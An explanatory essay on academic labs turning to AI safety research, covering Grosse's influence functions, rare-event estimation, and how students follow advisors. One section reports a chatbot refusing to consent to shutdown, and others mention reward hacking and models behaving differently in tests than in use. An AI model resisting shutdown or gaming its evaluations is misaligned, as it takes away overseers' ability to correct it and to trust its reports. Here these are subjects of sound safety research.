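The strongest argument for Bengio to hire staff is probably that time may be short. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, a student who began a five-year doctorate in 2023 will only just have finished. Staff, like the full-time researchers in Tübingen, can start at once, and a manager can move them when the plan changes. They can also do work that would make a poor thesis. Bengio told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering, such as preparing data and training models, which is essential but seldom gives a student an original contribution to defend.

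As a nonprofit, LawZero can also concentrate on one idea and hire only for Scientist AI. Bengio's group of 81 worked on subjects ranging from molecules to making neural networks run on cheaper hardware.

The most direct loss is the training Bengio gave his students. His former students include Mila's current scientific director, and he addressed his October 2026 letter to "the researchers I trained" and to those who had learned from his work. LawZero replaces some of this training through its stream of the MATS programme, where Bengio is a mentor, according to MATS's *Yoshua Bengio*. New students who want a doctorate in AI safety in Montreal have to apply to other professors, such as David Krueger, so they would lose Bengio's supervision but not necessarily the chance to study the subject.

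The loss of variety may matter more, though it is harder to measure. GFlowNets grew partly out of the search for new drugs, and nobody needed to foresee their use in safety research. A team hired to carry out a fixed plan is less likely to produce such a surprise. A doctoral student can also decline to follow the advisor, as Jain largely did, while an employee who loses interest in Scientist AI probably has to leave. Montreal as a whole should lose less than Bengio's group does, because Mila's other professors still cover many of the old subjects.

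Falet is doing a doctorate while working at LawZero, which could preserve some of the training. But a student in that position depends on Scientist AI for both salary and thesis, and could lose both if it fails.

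## Can a lab turn to safety and keep its old methods?

Yoshua Bengio reused some of his group's mathematics for Scientist AI but built it mostly with new people. A professor can also keep both the method and the people who know it, and change only the research question. That should be easier on students, because a student who has spent three years learning a technique can finish a thesis by applying it to a new question. Roger Grosse's lab at the University of Toronto is a well-documented example of this approach.

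### From faster training to influence functions

Some of Grosse's early work made neural networks learn faster. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The ordinary method computes the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, and takes a small step downhill. It ignores curvature, or how quickly the slope itself changes, so it can overshoot where the loss curves sharply and move slowly where the loss is nearly flat. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which approximates the curvature with little computation. A K-FAC step takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one but makes much more progress in reducing the loss.

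*Roger Grosse*, an older biography from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that supports his chair, describes his work on making neural networks train faster and generalise better. A newer version adds that he has recently used the understanding from this work to monitor and reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse had planned to build on his group's expertise. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse*, which dates from his time as an assistant professor, he said he would focus on safety as much as he could "while maintaining the quality of the research", and listed several directions that drew on that expertise, including better tools for understanding neural networks.

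Influence functions became one of those tools. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and other researchers brought it to deep learning in 2017. The formula is:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, z is the training example, L is the loss on that example, and f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data.

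The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last gradient gives the direction that would raise the loss on z, and the minus sign reverses it because extra weight on z lowers that loss. The inverse of H then rescales the shift in parameters, making it small in directions where a change would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data and much larger in directions where it wouldn't. The first gradient converts this shift into a change in the output.

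Suppose a model has only two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5 and no interaction between them. The inverse of H multiplies the first component by 0.25 and the second by 2. If the training example's gradient is (2, −1), each unit of extra weight moves the first parameter by −0.25 × 2 = −0.5 and the second by −2 × (−1) = +2. If the output's gradient is (1, 1), the influence is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. In a training set of 1,000 examples, adding a second copy of this example increases its weight by 1/1,000, so the output rises by about 0.0015. A researcher who left out the curvature would get −2 + 1 = −1 and wrongly conclude that the example lowered the output.

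In a large model, H has billions of rows and columns, which makes it too big to store or invert. Earlier researchers approximated the answer in a series of steps, often thousands, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Their largest model had 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a refined version of K-FAC to reach 52 billion in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

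K-FAC saves work by making two simplifying assumptions. It treats a network's layers as independent, so each layer has its own smaller curvature matrix. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the error signals that training sends back, so two small matrices can replace one large one. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC's two matrices have a million entries each, and inverting each one separately inverts the whole approximation. The refined version also corrects the estimated curvature in each of the main directions defined by the two matrices.

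Grosse and colleagues also add a constant, called damping, to every curvature, which keeps nearly flat directions from dominating the result. In the two-parameter example, damping of 0.5 would reduce the influence from 1.5 to about 0.56.

In both 2015 and 2023, the researchers' central calculation was to multiply a gradient by the inverse of an approximate curvature matrix. They used it to find the next training step in 2015 and the effect of a training example in 2023.

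### What the Toronto lab found

A chatbot asked to consent to being shut down refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning. In one experiment in the 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that did most to make this answer likely. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, doesn't want the crew to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

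Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. This matters for safety because a model that plans to avoid shutdown is much more alarming than one that imitates science fiction from its training data. They also found that influence was usually spread over many training passages, so deleting a handful would probably not remove a behaviour.

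The evidence for the conclusion about imitation is indirect. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, and they computed influences for the model before the further training that turned it into a chatbot. The formula also doesn't quite predict what retraining would do. In 2022 Juhan Bae, a student of Grosse's, found with him and others that in modern networks the formula approximates a small adjustment close to the trained parameters, so it would probably miss cases in which new data reorganise how a model works.

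Grosse needed a company's help to reach this scale. Most of the 2023 paper's authors, including Sam Bowman, were at Anthropic. According to the University of Toronto, Grosse now divides his time between the university and Anthropic's alignment team. A university lab could have developed the approximation alone, but it would have struggled to get access to a 52-billion-parameter model and its training data.

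The lab also carried over Grosse's earlier work on Monte Carlo techniques, which use random samples to estimate probabilities that are too hard to calculate. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies such techniques to text. The program extends many partial answers at once and concentrates on those that look likely to end up with a chosen property. Stephen Zhao, a doctoral student of Grosse's who worked on the paper, considers alignment necessary, though not sufficient, for AI that benefits people broadly. Grosse's 2024 fellowship has a closely related goal. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, he is looking for ways to bound the probability of rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, and to work out what a stage of training changed in a model.

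Neither student seems to have had to start again. Bae had co-written a 2021 paper on how networks' parameters change during training, which is good preparation for work on influence functions. Grosse still looks for the same skills in newcomers. MATS's *Roger Grosse* calls for trainees with a strong background in statistics or applied mathematics, especially numerical linear algebra, to improve influence functions and apply them to emergent misalignment. A measure of pivot size based on a paper's references might therefore rate this move as small, even though the purpose of the research changed a great deal.

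### Two statisticians in Alberta

Other researchers have brought a method to safety research through a single grant. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, asked 101 teams for full proposals and made its first 60 awards, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Two awards went to Bei Jiang and Linglong Kong, statisticians at the University of Alberta. Each gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert support (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

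Jiang is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million answers, a tester needs about three million answers in a row without a failure. Statisticians have better methods for such problems, but they are underused in AI, according to the Alberta AI institute where both researchers are members (Amii, 2026).

One such method is importance sampling. Researchers alter the model so that it fails often, then weight each failure to correct for the change. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten in the altered one. Each time it appears, it counts as 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001 of a failure. If it appears 100 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Getting that estimate from the original model would take millions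 of samples. But a model can fail in many ways, and if the altered model rarely produces some of them, the estimate may be far too low, or may jump when one finally appears.

Jiang's project appears to have published no results yet, but other researchers have shown that the idea can work. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's parameters to make chosen events more common, and tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its estimates are still rather imprecise. On the smaller of the two models, 95 percent of estimates for these events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Both models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters,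 because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

Kong's project studies how to correct a model after its release through online fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model while people use it. In this project, the extra training happens whenever the model starts to cheat or drift from its purpose. Kong wants to find out whether a modest number of corrections can reliably fix such behaviour or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. This project also appears to have no published results yet, which is unsurprising ten months after its announcement.

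The two Alberta projects keep the old methods only loosely. University of Alberta's *Bei Jiang* lists her interests as health outcomes, brain imaging and Bayesian models, but not rare-event estimation. She is applying her discipline's tools to safety more than her own lab's, so a student halfway through a thesis on brain scans couldn't simply continue it as safety research. Kong's earlier work is closer to the new project. University of Alberta's *Linglong Kong* lists online learning among his interests, and one of his papers, from December 2025, covers statistical estimates for data that arrive in a stream.

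Neither grant amounts to a turn to safety. Kong has held grants on brain imaging, parking, property prices and impaired drivers, often several at once, and Jiang has worked on credit risk and the productivity of trucks in oil-sands mines. Applied statisticians commonly take their methods from one subject to another, and AI safety could be just the latest subject. Funding for further safety work is also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

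### Three engineers at USC

At the University of Southern California (USC), Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, Paria Rashidinejad and Stephen Tu have $400,000 from Coefficient Giving to develop mathematical guarantees against harmful AI behaviour. Soltanolkotabi comes from optimization and statistics, Rashidinejad from reinforcement learning, and Tu from the control of robots and other machines that must stay stable in unpredictable conditions (Tang, 2026, *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors*).

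Rashidinejad already had a background in safety. She had been a postdoc at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to USC WiSE's *Paria Rashidinejad*, and became a professor only in 2024. Soltanolkotabi, the established professor, may have changed subjects, though his concern predates the grant. In 2019, he told USC Viterbi that researchers had "no idea" why their algorithms worked or failed, and thought this unacceptable in technologies such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

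The team has promised a lot for $400,000. It wants to prevent reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that developers use to judge it, and to stop models that behave well in tests from behaving badly in use. It also wants to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, and to let developers upgrade a model without rebuilding it. The last two goals would be worth pursuing even if nobody worried about safety.

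The team's closest published result appears to be *CrispEdit* (2026), a method for changing what a model has learned while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Like Grosse's work, it relies on curvature, making changes in directions where the loss is nearly flat. On one set of facts, an edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Its score on facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89 to 55 percent, while ordinary retraining lowered it to 48 percent. A rival method, AlphaEdit, scored 69 percent on those facts but made the edits less reliably. *CrispEdit* came out in February 2026, a month before USC publicised the grant, so it is better evidence of the team's existing abilities than of the grant's effect.

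### Is it old work under a new name?

A sceptic could reasonably say that these researchers are doing the same work as before and now calling it safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires a project to aim either to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions or to design systems that don't attempt them. Almost any research that makes AI more predictable could meet that requirement. For example, the Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to test a training algorithm that Silverstein had helped develop. They will check whether it can steer models towards aligned behaviour, but also whether a change to the model makes training faster.

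A better criterion is whether a result would change how someone trains, tests or releases a model, and whether that change is meant to prevent harm. Without the second condition, K-FAC would easily qualify because it makes training faster. Ideally, the researchers would say in advance which result should lead to which decision.

By this standard, the 2015 work on K-FAC isn't safety research. The 2023 paper on influence functions is a borderline case, because knowing that a plea not to be shut down resembles science fiction might reassure a developer but doesn't clearly call for a different decision. Later work with influence functions meets the standard more clearly. For *Concept Influence* (2026), researchers took training sets that were half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as insecure code or false medical advice. They ranked the examples by influence, removed some and retrained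 the model to see how its behaviour changed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on examples with high or low influence scores raised or lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, a result that a developer could use to clean a training set.

Labs that keep using training data attribution, which traces a model's behavior to examples in its training data, should do so cautiously. The most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers couldn't work out what made them harmful. They also tried scoring examples by how wrong and assertive they were, but filtering by those scores worked less well. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. Retraining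 is a more direct check, but it takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours on AI chips for it.

In principle, Jiang's project meets the criterion most clearly. If a developer's limit is one catastrophic failure in ten million uses and the estimate is one in a million, the developer shouldn't release the model. But the estimates have to be accurate enough to support that decision. If an estimate of one in 100 million can be off by up to a factor of 16, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1.6 billion to one in six million, and the developer's limit falls inside that range. Yang and colleagues also estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, while a released model receives a huge variety of prompts.

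Kong's project would be useful whichever way it turns out. If a few corrections reliably fix bad behaviour, developers can plan to make them after release. If not, they need to be more careful beforehand.

The USC project is harder to judge. A guarantee that holds for real models would affect how companies train them, but companies would adopt cheaper upgrades for commercial reasons, and *CrispEdit*'s results on edited facts provide little evidence about dangerous behaviour. The project would be more convincing if the team used the same method to remove a harmful behaviour and showed that the behaviour didn't return.

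### Why an old method may be the best contribution

One reply to the sceptic is that a method from another field is the most useful thing an outsider can bring. A statistician who took up red teaming would have less experience than established red teamers, but may know ways of estimating small probabilities that they have never needed. Another advantage of an established method is that its weaknesses are known. Grosse's group could say where influence functions were likely to mislead because it had already studied their errors.

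Grosse's work is good evidence for this reply, though he was never an outsider to machine learning. An approximation designed to speed up training helped make influence functions usable on much larger models. Rare-event estimation offers evidence from further afield. Yang and colleagues work in a business school division that studies decisions, risk and operations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), by a mathematician and computer scientists at Tulane University, estimates rare failures without training any additional model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points to further methods in statistical physics and computational chemistry that researchers could adapt.

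The reply is weaker when a method depends on conditions that AI systems don't meet. An engineer can often prove that a robot will stay stable because equations describe how it moves. Nobody has comparable equations for what a language model will do in a conversation, so Tu's experience with control may not carry over as readily as Jiang's statistical methods. Those methods require only a way to draw samples and calculate their probabilities.

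Outsiders may also choose problems that suit their tools over more important ones. Contact with people who work on safety full time should help. The Alignment Project offers its researchers an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout their work, and Grosse has such colleagues at Anthropic.

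## Do students take up the subject their advisor turns to?

When a professor turns to AI safety and the lab's students then write safety papers, the professor may have led them to the subject. It is also possible that students who already wanted to work on safety applied because of the professor's new reputation, or that students in the lab became interested first and persuaded the professor to take up the subject.

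If professors steer their students toward safety, a funder who wants more safety research gains several researchers by persuading one professor. If professors mostly attract students who had already chosen safety, some of those students would have studied it anyway, in another lab or at a company. If students persuade their professors, funders should probably start with students. Nobody seems to have measured how often each of these happens, so the direct evidence is mostly what students and professors have written about themselves.

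### Advisors who steer

A former doctoral student in Germany, who worked on technical AI safety and then quit, explains in *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* how supervisors limit what students study. Some students have little freedom because a professor won a grant for a project and hired them to work on it. Others can choose in principle, but they probably won't pursue an idea their supervisor hates, even a good one.

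Either kind of pressure can let a professor change what a lab studies without telling anyone to switch. The pressure should fall mainly on newcomers, who have no approved thesis topic yet. The few documented cases fit this. Three of Yoshua Bengio's earlier students kept their old subjects, and Angelica Chen at NYU added safety to hers.

Students who dislike a new direction may also leave. In *Conversation with Prof. Owolabi Legunsen on Research Fit, Advisor Capacity* (2026), a first-year doctoral student describes struggling to fit into a group's newer work on hardware and asking Legunsen about changing advisors. Legunsen advised taking the poor fit seriously but not treating early uncertainty as a sign of failure. The case has nothing to do with safety, but departures for this reason would distort a count of how many students take up their advisor's new subject. If everyone who dislikes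 the subject moves to another lab, all the remaining students will be working on it, and the whole group will seem to have followed the advisor.

### Applicants who had already chosen

Many students want to work on safety before they have an advisor. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* and says universities are "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

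*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites a similar observation by Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. In its strict sense, the term means working out the causal steps by which a network turns its input into its output. An advisor can hardly have steered a student toward the subject if the student arrived already interested in it.

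Some applicants evidently choose labs for their safety work, because experienced researchers warn them against giving it too much weight. One speaker in *AI safety applying to graduate studies* thinks applicants can focus too much on finding a supervisor who works explicitly on safety, and too little on finding a good advisor and interesting lab mates. The speaker thinks a safety paper differs from other papers mainly in its framing and emphasis.

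Admissions may also explain how students turn out, though people tend to credit the advisor. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* says its author has seen plenty of students become fine researchers under advisors with obvious shortcomings, and allows that the admission process might be much of the reason. Similarly, *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026*, by the organisers of a student society at the American university, reports that almost every member who completed a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, had expressed an interest in safety early on.

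A professor who only attracts such students can still add to the amount of safety research. The former student in Germany points out that a safety-minded applicant may take a doctoral place from someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that didn't get that applicant would have hired another safety researcher. So a professor's move into safety should add most when it gives a place to someone who would otherwise have had to study something else, and much less when the student had an offer from another safety lab.

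### Students who push

In the early days of deep learning, David Krueger saw professors tell students that the subject was a waste of time. The professors who said the same about alignment reminded him of that period. A student who got this answer could try to persuade the professor, drop the idea or leave.

Alex Turner changed advisors to move from computational chemistry to AI safety. In 2018 he was in the second year of his doctorate and had come to think that advanced AI was dangerous. *Swimming Upstream* (Turner, 2018) says his advisor disagreed about the importance of preparing for more advanced systems and seemed unlikely to support a change of subject. Leaving meant giving up a paid research position, with no promise of funding after the summer. Turner consulted friends, the university's confidential advice services and safety researchers around the world, then accepted an internship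 at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and found a new advisor. His old advisor argued against the move but accepted that it was Turner's decision.

A mathematics student who replied to Turner's post had an easier conversation because their advisors knew nothing about AI and so had no real opinion on whether safety mattered. Advisors in machine learning were more likely to have an opinion, and until recently it was often unfavourable.

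Other students have had some success in persuading professors. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician in Melbourne, partly credits a student for his interest in safety. At Georgia Tech, the organisers of the student AI safety society wrote in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that "no professors were actively interested in the topic" in the academic year 2024–25. They began asking professors to mentor projects anyway, with experienced students as managers. A simulation of how AI might develop drew in some senior professors, even if they found its assumptions ridiculous.

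The next year, the organisers met individually with about eight more professors. By their account, these meetings led to several new projects, verbal commitments from at least six professors to contribute to a safety research centre, and a go-ahead from the dean of computing. That is quick progress for a student club, but verbal commitments are easy to make, and none of this yet shows that any professor has changed their main subject.

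Student demand can also change what professors call their work without changing the work much. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016. A separate community later took up the same problems under the name mechanistic interpretability. Many of its members came from outside the field because they were worried about AI risk. They shared most of their results on blogs and forums, and language researchers complained that they kept rediscovering existing methods. Yet many language researchers adopted the new label. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student societies that discuss AI risk over meals.

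This is a half-joking explanation from two people who watched it happen, not a survey of advisors. But if they are right, student demand gives professors one reason to relabel research already under way.

### Eight invented students

Even complete records of a lab's theses would not show whether the advisor had steered anyone. In a hypothetical example, a professor of natural language processing turns to safety in the summer of 2022 with four students already in the lab, and four more join over the next two years.

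| Student | Started | Hoped to study when applying | Thesis topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2019 | Translation | Translation |
| Ben | 2020 | Grammar | Grammar |
| Carla | 2021 | Question answering | Question answering |
| Dan | 2021 | Alignment | Alignment |
| Eva | 2023 | Building chatbots | Why chatbots give harmful answers |
| Finn | 2023 | Alignment | Scalable oversight |
| Gita | 2024 | Interpretability | Interpretability |
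| Henry | 2024 | Translation | Translation |

One of the four earlier students is writing a safety thesis, compared with three of the four later ones. This difference could easily be luck, so it isn't strong evidence that the advisor steered students toward safety. Suppose four of the eight were always going to study safety, and chance alone decided who joined when. There are 70 ways to choose which four students joined later, and 17 of them include at least three of the safety students. Chance would therefore produce a difference at least this large, in this direction, about 24 percent of the time.

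The applications further weaken the case that the advisor steered students toward safety. Finn and Gita already wanted to study their current subjects when they came to the lab. Dan wanted to work on alignment before the professor did, and may have helped prompt the professor's change of subject. Only Eva changed plans, so the advisor could have steered at most one of the four students with safety theses.

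Even Eva might have ended up in the same place without any steering. ChatGPT came out while she was applying, and within a year or two studying how language models fail had become an ordinary part of language research. One way to allow for this is to look at a similar lab whose professor didn't change subject. Suppose two of that lab's four later students are writing theses that count as safety, and none of its four earlier students are. The share there has risen by 50 percentage points, the same as in the first lab, so the estimated effect of the pivot is 50 − 50 = 0.

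This comparison, known as difference-in-differences, would be misleading if the two labs affected each other. Finn and Gita might have joined the second lab if the first professor hadn't turned to safety. In that case, the pivot lowered the second lab's share, and the subtraction overstates the pivot's effect. If the second lab's students became interested in safety through the first professor's seminars, the subtraction understates the effect.

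Universities could answer this question much better with records they already hold. Application statements show what students wanted to study before they met the advisor, and grant records show who paid for their first projects. Departments also know which students left or changed advisors, which a lab's web page rarely mentions. Someone would still have to combine records from many labs, because eight students are far too few to support a general answer.

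### What studies of mentors found

Several research teams have used large databases to compare students with their mentors, looking mostly at how similar the two are and how well the students later do. None singled out mentors who had changed subject.

In *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), Xing, Sun and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, with papers published between 1960 and 2021. For each pair, they linked two papers if a later paper had cited both, and treated clusters of at least ten linked papers as topics. A topic was primary for the mentor if it made up a larger share of the mentor's papers than the median topic, and secondary otherwise. Topics on which only the student had published counted as new. They also measured the distance between the pair's work as the average number of links on the shortest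 path between the mentor's papers and the student's.

Students whose work was moderately distant from their mentor's later had more citations than those who stayed very close or moved very far away. This pattern held in all three fields, and also when the researchers measured distance by comparing the text of papers. Scientists in the top fifth by citations were more likely than others to combine their mentor's topics with new ones. Those who overtook their mentors had often had early success in the mentor's secondary topics.

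Most students (60 percent in chemistry, 61 percent in neuroscience and 56 percent in physics) never had more impact than their mentor on the topics they shared. In chemistry, about 37 percent had more impact than their mentor on secondary topics but not on primary ones, while only about 1 percent did the reverse. Part of that gap comes from how the topics are defined. Secondary topics are the ones on which the mentor published less, so a student needs fewer citations to get ahead there.

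Safety starts out as a secondary topic for an advisor who has just taken it up, but it can become primary as the advisor publishes more, so its initial label is a weak reason for a student to follow the advisor into it. Suppose an advisor has written 50 papers on vision, 25 on robotics, 15 on medical images and 10 on safety. The median is 20 papers per topic, so vision and robotics are primary and safety is secondary. If the advisor then writes 40 more papers, all on safety, the median rises to 37.5. Safety becomes primary and robotics becomes secondary, though the student may not have changed anything.

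The measure of distance has a similar problem. It compares the student's papers with everything the mentor ever wrote, but an advisor who has just pivoted knows one subject best and now cares about another. A thesis that applies the advisor's old methods to a safety question probably comes closest to the moderate distance at which students did best. Juhan Bae did roughly this in Roger Grosse's lab. A student who finishes a thesis on the old subject can still draw on the advisor's expertise but may get less of the advisor's attention. If the student instead starts on a part of safety that is also new to the advisor, the advisor will be very interested but won't have much expertise to offer.

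There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to a safety lab. The study left out computer science. Its whole-career comparisons cover only people who first published before 1990 and stayed in research for decades, so they leave out anyone who tried a bold change of topic and then had to quit. The statistical models accounted for only 16 to 20 percent of the variation in impact, even with factors such as the mentor's own citations included. In a smaller finding, students tended to have less impact if their mentor worked on many topics, which is less encouraging for students whose advisor pivots. Xing and colleagues suggest that mentors with very broad interests may give less support.

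Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, asked whether scientists resemble their advisors in how widely they explore. They counted the fields a scientist had entered, F, as the number of papers, N, grew, and fitted the curve

F ∝ N^β

where a higher β means that the scientist keeps entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72. Each time Simon's number of papers doubled, the number of fields grew by about 65 percent. For a specialised physicist with a β of 0.23, it grew by about 17 percent.

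Among 87,840 scientists, those whose advisors did wide-ranging research tended to do the same. The resemblance was slightly weaker for students who joined an advisor later and for pairs further apart in career age. Lin and colleagues interpret this as advisors passing on a style of research. But adventurous students could equally be choosing adventurous advisors, which is the same problem as in the invented lab.

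If advisors do pass on a style, students of a professor who has changed subject may learn to change subject too, which is different from learning to study safety. A student who picked up the habit might well leave safety for something else a few years later. Any such influence should also be a little weaker on an established professor's new students than it was on the first ones.

An advisor's career stage also matters, according to Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*. They compared 250,838 pairs of advisors and doctoral students at 312 American universities, all with students who graduated between 2006 and 2019. Advisors counted as early-career within 10 years of their own doctorate, mid-career within 20 and late-career after that. Students of early-career advisors published more and had more citations. Students of late-career advisors were more likely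 to keep working with people from the advisor's circle without the advisor. In mathematics and computing, their odds of doing so were 24 percent higher than those of students with early-career advisors.

In the same fields, students with early-career advisors had about 16 percent higher odds of getting a faculty job at an American university within five years. The difference was no longer clear after Hong and colleagues accounted for how much the students had published and been cited.

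A professor who pivots is usually in the middle or late group but new to the subject, and the study can't separate seniority from experience in a field. A senior advisor's main advantage may help students less after a pivot, because the advisor's old collaborators mostly know the old subject. For example, an algebraic geometer's former collaborators are unlikely to be hiring for an evaluations team. But a well-known professor can probably make new contacts in safety much faster than a beginner.

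Only one of these studies was devoted to computer science, and it examined co-authorship, not the subjects of the papers. Rosenfeld and Maksimov's *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) assembled about 14,000 student-advisor pairs and followed the 3,401 former students who were still publishing at least five years after graduating. About 57 percent had stopped writing papers with their advisor almost at once, 34 percent tapered off over about five years, and 9 percent continued.

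Those who stopped at once had the most citations five years after graduating, averaging 2,311 against 1,622 for those who carried on. They had also been more independent as students, writing 49 percent of their papers with the advisor, compared with 69 percent for the group that carried on. Rosenfeld and Maksimov can't say whether independence helped or whether strong students needed their advisors less. Computer scientists often do well without their advisor, which is mildly reassuring for a student whose advisor has moved on to safety. But most of the people in this study became independent after finishing their thesis, so the finding may not apply to students who lose their advisor's attention halfway through.

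### Ways around an unwilling advisor

Students can also learn about safety outside the lab. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, founded in 2022, is run entirely by students, with a few professors as advisors. More than 70 people take part each semester in its fellowship, a six-week reading and discussion course, according to Georgia Tech. The initiative's members published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years.

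Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science there, describes the society as "like a third lab". He uses it to recruit undergraduates for his projects and to keep up with what other researchers are discussing. The fellowship helped him apply to MATS, which connected him with more research funding. The organisers' account begins a little earlier, with a meeting to hear about his research. Matlin's case shows how a doctoral student can find support outside the lab, but neither account mentions what his advisor thought, so they don't establish that he needed this support because his advisor was unwilling.

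Doctoral students took about 20 of the society's roughly 169 fellowship places in 2025–26, or 12 percent. The rest went mostly to undergraduates, master's students and people from outside the university. So the society probably influences university labs mainly by producing applicants who already want to study safety. It also leads some people into other fields, including an undergraduate who joined in his first year and used the contacts he made there to start research on predicting protein structures.

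The society is much better at introducing people to safety than at supervising them. Technical reading groups ended the term at about half their starting size. When organisers set up and mentored six research projects themselves, they expected only two to produce anything publishable, and both took far longer than planned. They blamed a lack of time, but also noted that Georgia Tech has too few professors working on safety to give graduates of the fellowship an obvious next step. They had earlier sent students to SPAR, a programme that offers projects with outside mentors, but it quickly filled up.

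MATS is another source of mentors, and some of them are professors who have changed subject. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto holds a chair in generative models but now works mainly on how to keep governments and other institutions serving human interests once AI matches human abilities, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*. Students at other universities can apply to work on this question with him even if their own advisors have no interest in it. A professor's change of subject may therefore also influence students in other labs, whom a count of theses from the professor's own lab would miss. Few students can take this route, however, because getting into MATS is nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer.

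Students can also work on safety within an ordinary doctorate. *How to do a PhD in AI Safety*, written by a doctoral student, recommends having a research agenda different from the advisor's, arranging visits and internships elsewhere, and presenting ideas to suit the advisor's tastes. This should work best when the advisor is indifferent to safety. It won't help much if the advisor objects to the subject or if a grant pays the student to do something else.

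Turner's new advisor let him work on safety, but he still had to decide what was worth doing. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022), he says he didn't know where to start and relied too much on the opinions of well-known safety researchers. He was proud of his dissertation on the dangers of advanced AI and of two papers singled out at a leading conference. But he thought he should have dropped his main lines of research much earlier, because they were comfortable problems and not the most important ones. He doesn't say whether an advisor who knew the field would have told him to do that.

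## What did the turn cost the research a lab was already doing?

A professor who turns to AI safety has less time for earlier research. Part of the loss can be measured in citations, since researchers' papers on subjects new to them tend to attract fewer than their papers on familiar ones. The move also has drawbacks for students, grants and half-finished projects, and the evidence for these comes mostly from a few professors' CVs and web pages.

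*The Pivot Penalty in Research*, by Hill, Yin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), measures the citations lost when researchers change direction. Its main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and compares how far each paper departs from its author's recent work with how well the paper does.

### How far a paper moves

Each paper gets a pivot size between 0 and 1, based on the journals and other venues it cites. The researchers work out what share of the paper's references goes to each venue, then do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. If a is the list of earlier shares and b the list of new ones, then

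pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The fraction, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists match exactly and 0 when they share no venues.

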